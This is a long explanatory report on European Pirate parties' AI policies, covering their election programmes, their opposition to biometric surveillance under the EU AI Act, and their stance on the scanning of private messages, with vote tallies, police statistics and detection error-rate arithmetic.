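# Pirate parties on AI: surveillance, chat scanning, copyright and open source

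## Who the Pirate parties are and what they say about AI

Pirate parties are small political parties that campaign for privacy, free access to knowledge and open government. The first, Sweden's Piratpartiet, began in January 2006. The entrepreneur Rick Falkvinge put up a website calling for a party that would reform copyright and let people share music and films over the internet. He took the name from the entertainment industry's word for people who copy without permission. Membership jumped that May, after Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay, then the best-known file-sharing site. In 2009 the party won 7.1% of the Swedish vote and entered the European Parliament.

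Activists in other countries quickly copied the model. The German party adopted a basic programme at its founding meeting on 10 September 2006. The extended version, Pirate Party Germany's *Grundsatzprogramm* (2010), puts its chapter on copyright and non-commercial copying straight after the one on democracy. The Czech Pirate Party's *Průvodní dopis k finanční zprávě o volební kampani*, the covering letter to its 2025 campaign accounts, gives the party's registration date as 17 June 2009. Pirates' concern with copyright soon led them to object to surveillance as well. To stop people from sharing files, a state has to monitor who sends what to whom, and Pirates objected to that monitoring at least as much as to the fines.

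The principles they now apply to AI grew out of that quarrel. Pirates believe that citizens have a right to privacy but the state does not. In its position paper on cybersecurity, *Stanovisko Pirátů ke kybernetické bezpečnosti*, the Czech Pirate Party supports a digital and efficient state, a transparent administration and privacy for citizens. The European Pirate Party argues in its common programme for the 2024 European election, *Gemeinsames europäisches Wahlprogramm zur Europawahl 2024*, that transparency gives the powerless the power to check the powerful. Pirates also support free access to knowledge. In a plain-language German version of the European programme, Pirate Party Germany opposes monopolies on information and wants public offices to process citizens' data with free software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, wherever a free alternative exists.

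Some older Pirate demands cover AI without mentioning it. In its manifesto for the 2021 federal election, *Wahlprogramm der Piratenpartei Deutschland zur Bundestagswahl 2021*, Pirate Party Germany rejects the collection, storage and matching of biometric data without specific cause, which rules out most face recognition in public places. The party would also require makers of surveillance software to release their complete source code to everyone, not only to a parliamentary oversight committee. It uses "surveillance software" to mean spyware, programs that let outsiders into a computer without the user's knowledge, so this demand applies to AI systems only by extension.

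### Who speaks for the Pirates, and with what power

Pirate Parties International (PPI), the worldwide association of Pirate parties, is a non-governmental organisation that does not run in elections. The European Pirate Party, the federation of the parties in Europe, adopts the common programme for European elections and takes part in EU consultations. In June 2026, for instance, it published its input on the Digital Networks Act, a planned telecoms law. The national parties hold the seats and votes, and the German and Czech parties have mattered most on AI.

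The Pirate parties' strength in the European Parliament has shrunk. The Czech figures below come from the European Parliament's *Results by national party* and electionseuropeennes.eu for 2019, and from the Czech Statistical Office's *Czechia has chosen new members of the European Parliament* (2024) for 2024. The German shares come from the Federal Returning Officer's *2024 European election* (2024), and the Luxembourg shares from the Luxembourg government.

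| Pirate party | Vote share 2019 | Seats 2019 | Vote share 2024 | Seats 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 13.95% | 3 | 6.20% | 1 |
| Germany | 0.7% | 1 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 7.7% | 0 | 4.92% | 0 |

The German seat was never secure. Germany sets no minimum share for European elections and has 96 seats to fill, so 0.7% of the vote was enough in 2019. In 2024 the Family Party won a seat with 0.6%, and the Pirates just missed one with 0.5%. Patrick Breyer, the lawyer who held the seat, had by then become the Pirates' most prominent opponent of surveillance. He left the Parliament in 2024 but still campaigns and has a large website. The site is a good source for what he and his party argued, but its coverage of everything else is partisan.

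Markéta Gregorová of the Czech party is the only Pirate among the European Parliament's 720 members. She sits with the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Green and regionalist parties, and has negotiated for it on the scanning of private messages.

The Czech Pirates have had far more power at home than any sister party. They won 22 of the 200 seats in the lower house in 2017 and only four in 2021, when they ran in an alliance with a party of mayors, but they still joined the government. Ivan Bartoš, then party leader, became deputy prime minister for digitalisation and minister for regional development. According to the party's candidate profiles, *Medailonky kandidátů do republikového předsednictva*, he saw to the creation of a state Digital and Information Agency. In September 2024 the prime minister dismissed him over the botched launch of a digital system for building permits, and the party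 left the coalition. Zdeněk Hřib, a physician and former mayor of Prague, has led the party since November 2024.

The party recovered under Hřib, winning 8.97% of the vote and 18 seats in October 2025, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *After four years, voters changed the composition of the Chamber of Deputies* (2025). Two of those seats belong to Greens who ran with the Pirates, according to the Massachusetts Pirate Party's *Pirates Win 18 Seats in Czech Parliament* (2025). But Andrej Babiš's party ANO won the election with 80 seats and formed a government without the Pirates. They therefore have less say over the country's digital policy than when they ran it, even though they have four times as many seats.

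A lone member's influence in Brussels depends on how the EU makes its laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal, and Parliament cannot introduce a bill itself. Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, then each adopt a position. In Parliament, a committee does most of the work under a lead negotiator, the rapporteur. Each political group may name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate on its behalf, so even a member of a tiny party can take part in the negotiations. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators for both bodies then meet the Commission in private, in a trilogue, and their compromise becomes law only if Parliament and the Council both approve it. The European Pirate Party's common programme complains that the Commission dominates this process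 at Parliament's expense. Individual Pirates have more often criticised the national governments. When Pirate members opposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, a European Pirate Party press release (2024) quoted the Czech member Marcel Kolaja blaming those governments for crippling it.

### What the programmes contain on AI

The European Pirate Party's 2024 programme devotes five sentences to AI in general, under the heading "Personal Integrity" in its digital rights chapter, *Human Rights in the Digital Era*. The party writes that AI "serves as a useful tool for humanity" but should not undermine people's freedoms or limit their ability to make their own choices. It wants AI development to meet the highest ethical standards and exclude discriminatory bias and profiling. It also wants lawmakers to regulate the field closely so that individual citizens benefit.

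This offers little concrete policy. The party names no regulator, sets no test for bias and puts no particular duty on developers, so any mainstream party could probably endorse it.

The party is more specific in the parts of the chapter about surveillance. It would let the authorities retain personal data only on people suspected of committing or preparing a crime, and would abolish "routine, automated, and untargeted data processing". It wants public spaces free of biometric identification and of automated behavioural monitoring, which is software that flags conduct as abnormal without necessarily identifying anyone. It opposes automated profiling that sorts people into risk categories. It wants the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency to examine every existing and planned surveillance power for its effectiveness, cost, side effects and alternatives. It also wants the EU to stop funding research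 into technology that interferes with fundamental rights, and gives the example of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested automated lie detection on travellers at borders. Most of these demands are effectively about AI, though they don't name it, and a reader can learn much more about Pirate policy from them than from the five sentences.

In July 2021, the German party set out its views on the economics of AI in reply to a questionnaire that an industry body, the KI Bundesverband, had sent the parties before the federal election. The reply, Pirate Party Germany's *Ihre Wahlprüfsteine zur Bundestagswahl* (2021), predates ChatGPT by more than a year and is best read as history. In places it reads as business-friendly. The Pirates wanted the federal government to invest an extra €1.5 billion a year in AI research and start-ups, and argued that public money would lower the risk for private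 investors. They also proposed regional "KI-HUBs" to advise companies and help them introduce AI. They wanted AI in school and university curricula, further training for employees and interested citizens, and a culture less hostile to AI.

On oversight, the same reply has a very different emphasis from the later European text. The industry body had asked which German authority should supervise AI under the coming EU law, and whether the country needed a new one. The party answered that a separate authority would be rather counterproductive, because AI concerns every ministry and office. It instead proposed a central steering body, either under a new digital ministry or as a "National AI Council", to follow the technology and adjust the government's strategy. This body was meant to make that strategy work, and the party did not mention giving it any policing role. The two texts do not strictly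 contradict each other, since one can want close regulation and leave enforcement to existing authorities.

The German party also raised basic income in its answers. Asked about a premium for small firms that adopt AI, it took no position on the premium but argued for an unconditional basic income, because a failed business idea should not leave its founder in poverty. It did not present basic income as a remedy for jobs lost to AI, or discuss such losses anywhere in the reply.

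The Czech Pirate Party comes closer to addressing the question of work. In *Máme plán, jak nakopnout ekonomiku* ("We have a plan to kick-start the economy"), which is undated but apparently from the 2025 campaign, the party promises a good retraining system so that people can profit from technological change and need not fear it. Companies that invest in AI, robotics, digital production or clean technology would write off the cost against tax faster, and small and medium-sized firms would get the most help. The party does not say in this passage how many workers might need retraining or who would pay for it.

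The Czech party also wants to use AI in public offices, to automate work and cut needless bureaucracy. It would widen the remit of the Digital and Information Agency, which dates from Bartoš's time in office. The agency would oversee the development of the state's AI applications and guarantee that they run safely. Unlike the European programme, this proposal gives a named institution a specific task, though only for the government's own systems. AI was hardly a main theme of the campaign, however. The European Pirate Party's own summary, *Czech Pirate Party in the run-up to the elections!* (2025), covers housing, taxes, transparency and a modern state but doesn't mention AI.

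The plan for a modern state also raises a problem that neither party text addresses. The Czech Pirates want citizens to give the state each piece of information only once. Offices would then share it, from the population register to the tax administration and the insurers, and the state would calculate people's taxes from data it already holds, as Denmark does. This is routine, automated processing of everyone's data, the kind of thing the European Pirates want to abolish. Their demand concerns policing, though, and calculating taxes is very different from keeping files on suspects, so the two positions are probably compatible. But protecting citizens would then depend on strict limits on who may use the linked data and for what, and those limits matter more once AI tools process the data. This tension is an inference from comparing the two programmes; the parties themselves have not argued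 about it.

Pirate Parties International (PPI) also approached AI as a campaign tool. It called the first meeting of its AI working group for 24 February 2024, in a voice channel on the chat service Discord. According to the announcement, *AI Working Group Meeting on Feb. 24 at 20:00 UTC*, the main topic was how AI could support individual Pirate parties, from "optimising election campaigns" to running their organisations more efficiently. Ethics, safety, bias reduction and "responsible development" followed. The announcement is weak evidence of what PPI believes about AI, because it is only an invitation and contains no policy.

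The word "safety" in that invitation is the closest any of these texts comes to the dangers that occupy much of the wider AI debate. None of them, whether the European chapter on digital rights, the German answers of 2021 or the Czech plans for AI in public offices and business investment, addresses catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They also don't cover general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots that can take on many different tasks. The date may explain these omissions in the German answers. But the European programme is from 2024, when the AI Act already had rules for such models, including extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". It is unclear from the programme whether the Pirates thought those rules too weak, too strict or about right.

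## Biometric surveillance and the vote against the AI Act

The Pirates' most specific demand on AI is that public spaces be free of biometric identification and behavioural monitoring. Biometric identification means recognising people by bodily features, usually the face. The European Pirate Party counts both practices as "biometric mass surveillance". It opposes them whether the images are live or recorded, and it allows no exception for finding terrorists or missing children.

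Breyer led the Greens/EFA group's campaign for such a ban. In his *Historic vote* (2023) and other press releases that year, he argued mainly that even an exception for a single fugitive exposes everyone at a station to the search, because the software has to measure every passing face and compare it with a list. Police are looking for thousands of people at any time, so a government could always find a reason to keep the cameras running. A week before Parliament's main vote, he called the requirement of a court order "a mere formality" in his *AI Act* (2023).

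Breyer also argued that people who feel watched stop standing up for their rights, and that they learn to conform when software reports "abnormal" conduct. A more authoritarian government might also take control of today's cameras later. These objections apply even if the software makes no mistakes. He also made three factual claims that need evidence: that up to 99% of alarms are false, that the systems discriminate against under-represented groups, and that live face recognition has never prevented a terrorist attack.

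### From a full ban to a conditional one

On 6 December 2022, the member governments agreed a position on the AI Act that allowed police to use live recognition in exceptional cases. Patrick Breyer attacked it the same day in *EU governments open door for biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, warning that it would "enable a dystopian future" and blaming the ministers of the 27 states. He did not mention that one of them, the Czech digital minister Ivan Bartoš, led a Pirate party. The Czech Republic held the Council's rotating presidency at the time, and the Council of the EU's official announcement, *Council of EU* (2022), quotes Bartoš praising "a delicate balance" between innovation and "full respect of the fundamental rights of our citizens".

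The two Pirates contradicted each other in public. Their jobs explain some of this, because a minister who chairs talks between governments has to find a majority and then present the result. Bartoš's statement does not mention face recognition, so it is weak evidence that he personally favoured the exceptions. But he did not have to describe the text as fully respecting fundamental rights.

Parliament's two lead committees, by contrast, voted on 11 May 2023 to back a full ban, by 57 to 36 with 10 abstentions, according to the European Pirate Party's *AI Act* (2023). Breyer wanted the full chamber to extend the ban to behavioural monitoring, which France was planning to introduce, and members of four political groups proposed that extension.

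When Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, the centre-right European People's Party made a last-minute attempt to weaken the ban on face recognition, according to *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* by the digital rights campaign group EDRi. The attempt failed, and the ban on live recognition held by 335 votes to 235, Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) reported for Euronews. By Breyer's account, the ban on behavioural monitoring lost by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, and would have passed if fifteen opponents had changed sides. Parliament then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

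All four Pirate members sounded pleased that day. In the European Pirate Party's *Historic vote* (2023), Kolaja welcomed the bans on social scoring and emotion recognition, Gregorová called the Act "an important starting point", and Mikuláš Peksa, the third Czech member, liked the duty to report AI systems' carbon footprint.

The Pirates dropped their support after the trilogue, in which Parliament gave up its unconditional ban on live recognition as part of a deal reached on 9 December 2023. Amnesty International blamed pressure from the member states in *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, as did the Pirates. When the committees approved the deal in February 2024, Patrick Breyer's *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act* still credited the party with two successes. One was the ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating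 them worse for it in unrelated settings. The other was Kolaja's work on e-proctoring, software that watches students during online exams. He had feared that it would wrongly flag students for cheating, especially those with disabilities or dark skin, and the Act puts such software under the stricter rules for high-risk systems.

The Pirates did not consider this enough. On 13 March 2024, the European Pirate Party's *Pirates* (2024) announced that their members would vote against the entire law. Kolaja said its negatives outweighed its positives. Parliament adopted it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Kolaja blamed "national governments", although his own party was part of one throughout the trilogue.

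### What the final law forbids and permits

The Act treats live identification and searches of recordings very differently. The table is based on the legal text in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The start dates come from the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act.

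| | Live identification by police | Searches of recordings by police |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Permitted aims | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed crimes | Anything linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding or a foreseeable threat of a crime; finding a specific missing person |
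| Minimum seriousness of a suspect's crime | On the Act's list, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | None |
| Approval | From a court or independent authority beforehand; in urgent cases, police must apply within 24 hours | Police must apply beforehand or within 48 hours; no approval for the first identification of a suspect |
| National law | The state must pass one first | The Act does not demand one |
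| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

For live use, police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and limit each use to particular times, places and people. Whether the pictures are live or recorded, police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output.

Breyer's charge that Parliament set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and ended up legitimising it is too strong as a description of the rules on live recognition. On paper, those rules reduced police powers, because EU law had previously contained no specific ban and the Act introduced one. A state can lift the ban only by passing its own law, within set limits, and may also adopt stricter rules.

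His practical objection is harder to dismiss. He counted more than 6,000 people wanted under European arrest warrants for the crimes on the Act's list, and concluded that searching for them could justify permanent surveillance of any public space. A court that followed the text could not approve this, because it has to limit each use to what is strictly necessary. But the Act sets no maximum number of names, cameras or days, and it does not stop police from applying again when an approval runs out. The extent of surveillance therefore depends in large part on how strict the judges are.

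Breyer warned that police could use face recognition on recordings "even for petty offences". He was correct, as the Act sets no threshold for how serious the offence must be. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch reached the same conclusion. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) pointed out that negotiators had removed an earlier limit to serious cross-border offences, and that a vague reference to the "threat" of a crime could now be enough. They added that the restrictions do not bind private companies, and that states can exempt whatever they consider relevant to national security.

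Breyer also said that governments would still be able to use behavioural monitoring, racial classification and "video lie detectors". He was mostly wrong about racial classification, because the Act bans systems that infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, although a loosely worded exception lets police categorise such data. He was largely right about behavioural monitoring. Solarczyk Krausová explains in *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, a legal analysis from the Czech Academy of Sciences, that police may not use nervous tics to flag a traveller as a likely criminal, but may let software look for a weapon or for someone climbing a security fence. Software that flags people for loitering would fall somewhere between those examples.

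He was also right about lie detectors. The Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Police may use it in questioning, though the Act classifies it as a high-risk system.

Breyer already knew that technology from a lawsuit over iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border project whose software looked for signs of lying in travellers' tiny facial movements. He had asked the responsible EU agency for the project's documents, and he sued after it released only some of them in January 2019. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, covers both rulings. In December 2021 the EU's General Court partly annulled the agency's refusal because it had not examined his request fully and had disclosed too little. Breyer appealed to get the rest, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. The judges accepted that the public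 can have a genuine interest in research it has paid for, but held that this general interest did not by itself outweigh the companies' commercial interests.

Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* presents this as a victory, and he did obtain and publish many documents. But the second ruling left passages on the technology's legality and ethics blacked out. Breyer says the released parts prove that everyone involved knew using the technology would be illegal, but this is his own interpretation.

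### The police case and the figures

Governments accept that live recognition is intrusive. The Act's preamble states that it can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling, which is the chilling effect Breyer describes. Governments argue that some aims outweigh this harm. If a kidnapper is moving a child through a city, or police expect an attack on a particular station, a short scan of bystanders seems a minor intrusion by comparison. Police add that the cameras find dangerous people who would otherwise stay at large, and that officers check each alert before they act.

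London's police have used live facial recognition heavily. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, which is outside the EU, but the London figures are directly relevant to Breyer's claims. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that between September 2024 and September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces and the deployments led to 962 arrests. Over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The system raised ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people misidentified, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

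These numbers do not fit a false-alarm rate of 99%. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. Breyer spoke of rates "up to" 99%, and a share that high can occur when hardly anyone in the crowd is on the list. But in his June 2023 speech to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence*, he gave the figure as 99% "of citizens", which cannot be what he meant.

Other British deployments show how much results depend on the location and the watchlist. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, which produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, and one alert is too few to judge accuracy, but the trial evidently caught nobody. In the south London district of Croydon,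 fixed cameras scanned 470,000 people with one false alert and no wrongful arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

The evidence on discrimination is less clear. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged were Black. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The proportion also depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the list, so ten cases cannot show whether the system is biased. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software independently and, according to the police, found it accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the settings they use, which require a match score of at least 0.6. That result applies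 only to this software at those settings, so a force that lowered the threshold to catch more people could not rely on it.

In 2026 a court found the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition compatible with human rights law. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had wrongly identified in February 2024, brought the challenge with Big Brother Watch and described being stopped as "intimidating". The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports over 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and public support of around 80%.

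This evidence therefore contradicts Breyer's statement that the technology is too unreliable "to be of any use". It is consistent with his claim about terrorism, since the London force cites rapists, stalkers and people who had evaded the courts for years, but no foiled attack. It also supports his point about scanning everyone, because the cameras scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest. The police's own examples suggest that the technology's uses spread. One man went to prison after the cameras flagged him for a check on whether he was obeying a court order about his internet browsing. As far as the force describes it, that check would fit none of the AI Act's exceptions.

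### New rules and new cameras since 2025

The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The ban on live recognition did not change, but lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Those duties include the conditions for searching recordings, so until December 2027 police need no approval under the AI Act for such searches, although data protection law still applies. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply. The amendment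 also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

Germany has moved far from the Pirate position. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch could still appeal to a coalition agreement that ruled out biometric recognition in public spaces. On 10 July 2026, under a different coalition, the Bundestag voted to let the federal police use live facial recognition, as taz reported in *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The change also brings AI cameras to railway stations. In a hostile commentary, *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, Schwarzbeck (2026) notes that only Mannheim had automated video surveillance until Frankfurt adopted it a year earlier. In August the state of Baden-Württemberg announced plans for remote biometric identification in response to an attack on Berlin's Pride event, according to the Stuttgarter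 Zeitung's *Biometrische Fernidentifikation* (2026).

Further bills would let the police and the migration office search the internet for faces. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that experts at a Bundestag hearing in September called the bills far too broad and unconstitutional. The bills may also conflict with the AI Act, which bans using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Solarczyk Krausová notes that this ban does not apply to collection without AI, so a conflict would depend largely on how the search tool works.

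Breyer warned in 2024 that the Act would serve governments as "an instruction manual", and the German vote gives that prediction some support. The vote does not prove that the Act caused the change, since a government that wanted the cameras could have sought them anyway. The German Pirates rejected this kind of matching in their 2021 manifesto but hold no seats in the Bundestag.

The clearest sign of official interest in Czechia is the Interior Ministry's funding of AISEE, an AI tool for searching videos and photographs. The same grant supported Solarczyk Krausová's article. If the police used such a tool to identify people in recorded street footage, they would be doing what the European Pirates want banned outright, and the AI Act's conditions for this use would not apply before December 2027.

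## Scanning of private messages

Chat scanning is the automated search of private messages for child sexual abuse material or grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. Opponents call the EU's laws on it "chat control". Pirates object to chat scanning, as Breyer did to face recognition, because it searches everyone to find a few people.

EU privacy law normally forbids providers to search private messages, but the interim regulation of 2021 is a temporary exemption that lets them do so voluntarily. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), five companies reported on their use of the exemption for 2023 and 2024: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo. The CSA Regulation would replace the exemption with permanent rules. The Commission's proposal of May 2022 included detection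 orders, which would oblige a provider to search messages, even on encrypted services. Parliament and the member governments have rejected scanning encrypted messages but still disagree about the rest of the regulation.

### How the software searches

Fingerprint matching finds only copies of abuse images that investigators already know about. The software turns each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of codes for known images. Some codes match only exact copies, while others also match cropped, resized or filtered versions. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its code. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, has been in use for over 15 years and does not rely on AI.

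The other two methods are image classification and text analysis for grooming. Image classifiers learn from labelled examples to estimate whether an uncatalogued picture shows abuse. Text analysis rates a conversation on a series of characteristics and calculates an overall probability of grooming. In both cases, the company chooses how high the score must be before a person reviews the material. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent users.

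A provider can't scan messages on its servers if the service uses end-to-end encryption, because only the sender and the recipient can decrypt them. The software would have to check each message on the user's device before the app encrypts it, which is known as client-side scanning. The encryption would stay mathematically sound, but a program on the phone could still report what the user wrote. More than 500 scientists rejected the method in an open letter in September 2025. Breyer quotes them in *‘Danger to Democracy’* as saying that it "inherently undermines the protections that end-to-end encryption is designed to guarantee". According to TechRadar's *Its just smoke and mirrors*, they also feared "function creep", meaning that governments might later use the same scanners to look for other things.

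### The Pirate case

The Pirates oppose searching private messages without suspicion. They would let investigators search a suspect's messages if a judge ordered it, and would keep encryption intact. As shadow rapporteur for the Greens/EFA group, Breyer helped write similar limits into Parliament's 2023 position. Gregorová now has that role in the trilogue.

Breyer has continued to campaign from outside Parliament. He comments on each round of talks, and his website directs readers to a tool for contacting politicians. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (September 2026), he credited public pressure and Parliament's firmness with preventing a "dirty deal" to legalise mass scanning permanently.

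Gregorová's main argument is legal. In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik (Rudl, 2026), she says that any text allowing mass surveillance is unlawful and would fail in court. On this view, Parliament is respecting the rule of law by refusing to give way. A new regulation can override the ordinary privacy rules, but not the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above it. The Court of Justice's 2015 Schrems judgment supports her argument. It held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

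However, that case concerned access by the state, and the governments now want to let companies decide whether to scan. A court might treat this differently, though Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, thinks it should not. He told Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, that mass surveillance without cause does not become compatible with the rule of law just because providers do it voluntarily. Gregorová's prediction is plausible, but the precedent does not justify so much certainty.

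The Pirates also propose ways to protect children without reading messages. Breyer has campaigned for apps with safe default settings, so that strangers cannot contact a child unasked and the app warns users before they send a nude picture. He also wants a new EU centre to search the public internet for abuse images, and he wants to require police to get any such images they find removed. Negotiators have largely accepted the idea of such a centre. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that it could look for known and new material in public cloud storage and on social media. These measures might make grooming harder and clear images from public sites, but they would rarely expose an abuser who shares pictures privately and whom nobody yet suspects.

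### The case for scanning

Supporters of scanning want to use it to find child abusers. In 2024 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house that receives the companies' reports, counted about 950,000 reports concerning the EU, containing 2.65 million images, videos and other files. The European Commission concludes that voluntary scanning makes "a significant contribution" to protecting children, because it helps police identify victims and stops the circulation of pictures that would harm them again. It has also argued that a legal gap would make it easier to distribute material and groom children undetected, according to CADE's *The European Commission proposes extending interim rules on voluntary detection*.

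The child-protection coalition ECLAG (2026) says that 99% of the images and videos reported in recent years came from platforms using detection technology. It argues that public tips and police work could never match that volume. It adds that in more than ten years of use, there has been no sign that false alarms are common or that courts have tried innocent people.

Police also rely on the reports. The German detectives' union, the BDK, says that a considerable share of investigations into abuse images begins with these reports, which mostly concern private spaces such as messengers, mailboxes and cloud storage. But the union rejects compulsory chat scanning as too great an intrusion on confidential communication.

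Governments disagree mainly about the two AI methods. Lists of known fingerprints don't cover a picture that an abuser took yesterday, or a conversation in which an adult persuades a child to send one. In both cases, the child may still be in danger. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, although some of that increase may reflect more diligent reporting. Offenders can also use generative AI to make new abuse images, which have no fingerprint on file either. NCMEC's worldwide reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 to 67,000 in one year.

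A German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 records governments' closed-door arguments about scanning. According to the Chinese-language digest *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), at least nine states want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. France said governments had already made a concession to Parliament by giving up the scanning of encrypted content, and France and Hungary called grooming a red line. Spain cited a Spanish organisation's discovery of more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This example is weak support for scanning private messages, since TikTok is mainly for public videos.

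### What the figures can and cannot settle

The official data do not show how many children the police found because of scanning. Germany counted 19,344 child victims in 2024, but that number includes cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children it identified through NCMEC reports, and found six in a year when it received 18,276 reports. The other countries counted more than 2,000 children in total, but several of them also could not tell which cases had begun with a provider's report.

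The Commission concedes that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the interim regulation is proportionate, yet concludes that there are "no indications" that it is disproportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer criticises this as an argument from ignorance. He has a point, because the Commission cannot count missing data in favour of the law, especially when member states had a duty to collect them. But he goes too far when he speaks of "a total failure in data collection", since some of the figures, though incomplete, support the Commission.

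German police figures show that scanning often leads to reports about people who have committed no crime. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry (BMI), the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the government's abuse commissioner (UBSKM), gives 205,728 NCMEC reports for 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, so about 99,000, or 48%, were not. The proportion was similar in 2023, based on the Bundestag's figure of 89,336 relevant reports. Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, said his office passed cases on to the state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

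A report can be irrelevant even if the software made no mistake. A US company may report material that is legal in Germany, and Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives describe nothing illegal under Swedish law. Several reports can also concern one user, which may partly explain the gap between 106,353 relevant reports and 16,000 referrals. Still, in one year companies sent German police around 99,000 reports that turned out not to describe a crime. ECLAG may be right that wrongful prosecutions are rare, but people can lose their privacy without being prosecuted.

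The companies' own error rates look much lower. Meta put its rate at 0.12% for 2024, having restored 1,800 of the 1.5 million items it acted on. That figure includes only people who appealed and won, so it leaves out anyone who gave up or never complained. The published rates for the three methods are also hard to compare, because they measure different things:

| Method | AI? | Published error rate | What the rate measures |
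|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint matching (PhotoDNA) | No | At most 1 in 50 billion | Share of harmless images that the tool flags |
| Image classifier (Thorn) | Yes | 0.1% | Share of harmless images that the tool flags |
| Text analysis for grooming (Yubo) | Yes | 13% | Share of flagged cases that turn out to be wrong |

Even a 0.1% error rate produces many false alarms when a classifier scans billions of items. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. A classifier with that error rate would have flagged about 9.6 million harmless items. Even if it had also caught all 26,000 real ones, more than 99% of its alarms would have been false. Microsoft may have missed a lot of abuse material, but if there were ten times as much of it, about 97% of the alarms would still be false.

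By the same arithmetic, fingerprint matching produces far fewer false alarms. At PhotoDNA's estimated rate, 9.6 billion items would produce about 0.2 false alarms, so probably none. Mistakes do happen in practice. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its matching tool flagged in 2024, about half a percent of the alarms rather than 99%. For grooming, the example very likely holds if the software reads everyone's conversations, because grooming is rare among them. Yubo's 13% does not disprove this, since it comes from one app with its own users and threshold.

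The Commission's report obscures the problem. Thorn, the US organisation that developed one classifier, stated that 99% of the items the classifier flags are abuse material, and the report treats this as equivalent to an error rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if at least one in eleven scanned items is abuse material, but in Microsoft's traffic the proportion was about one in 370,000.

Companies can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then they miss more abuse. They can also have staff check the results before anything reaches the police, as Google did with possible new material in 2023. That protects people from false accusations but still lets strangers look at their private pictures. The scientists' 2025 letter concluded that current detectors would raise far too many false alarms and miss far too much abuse to be used on the messages of hundreds of millions of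 people.

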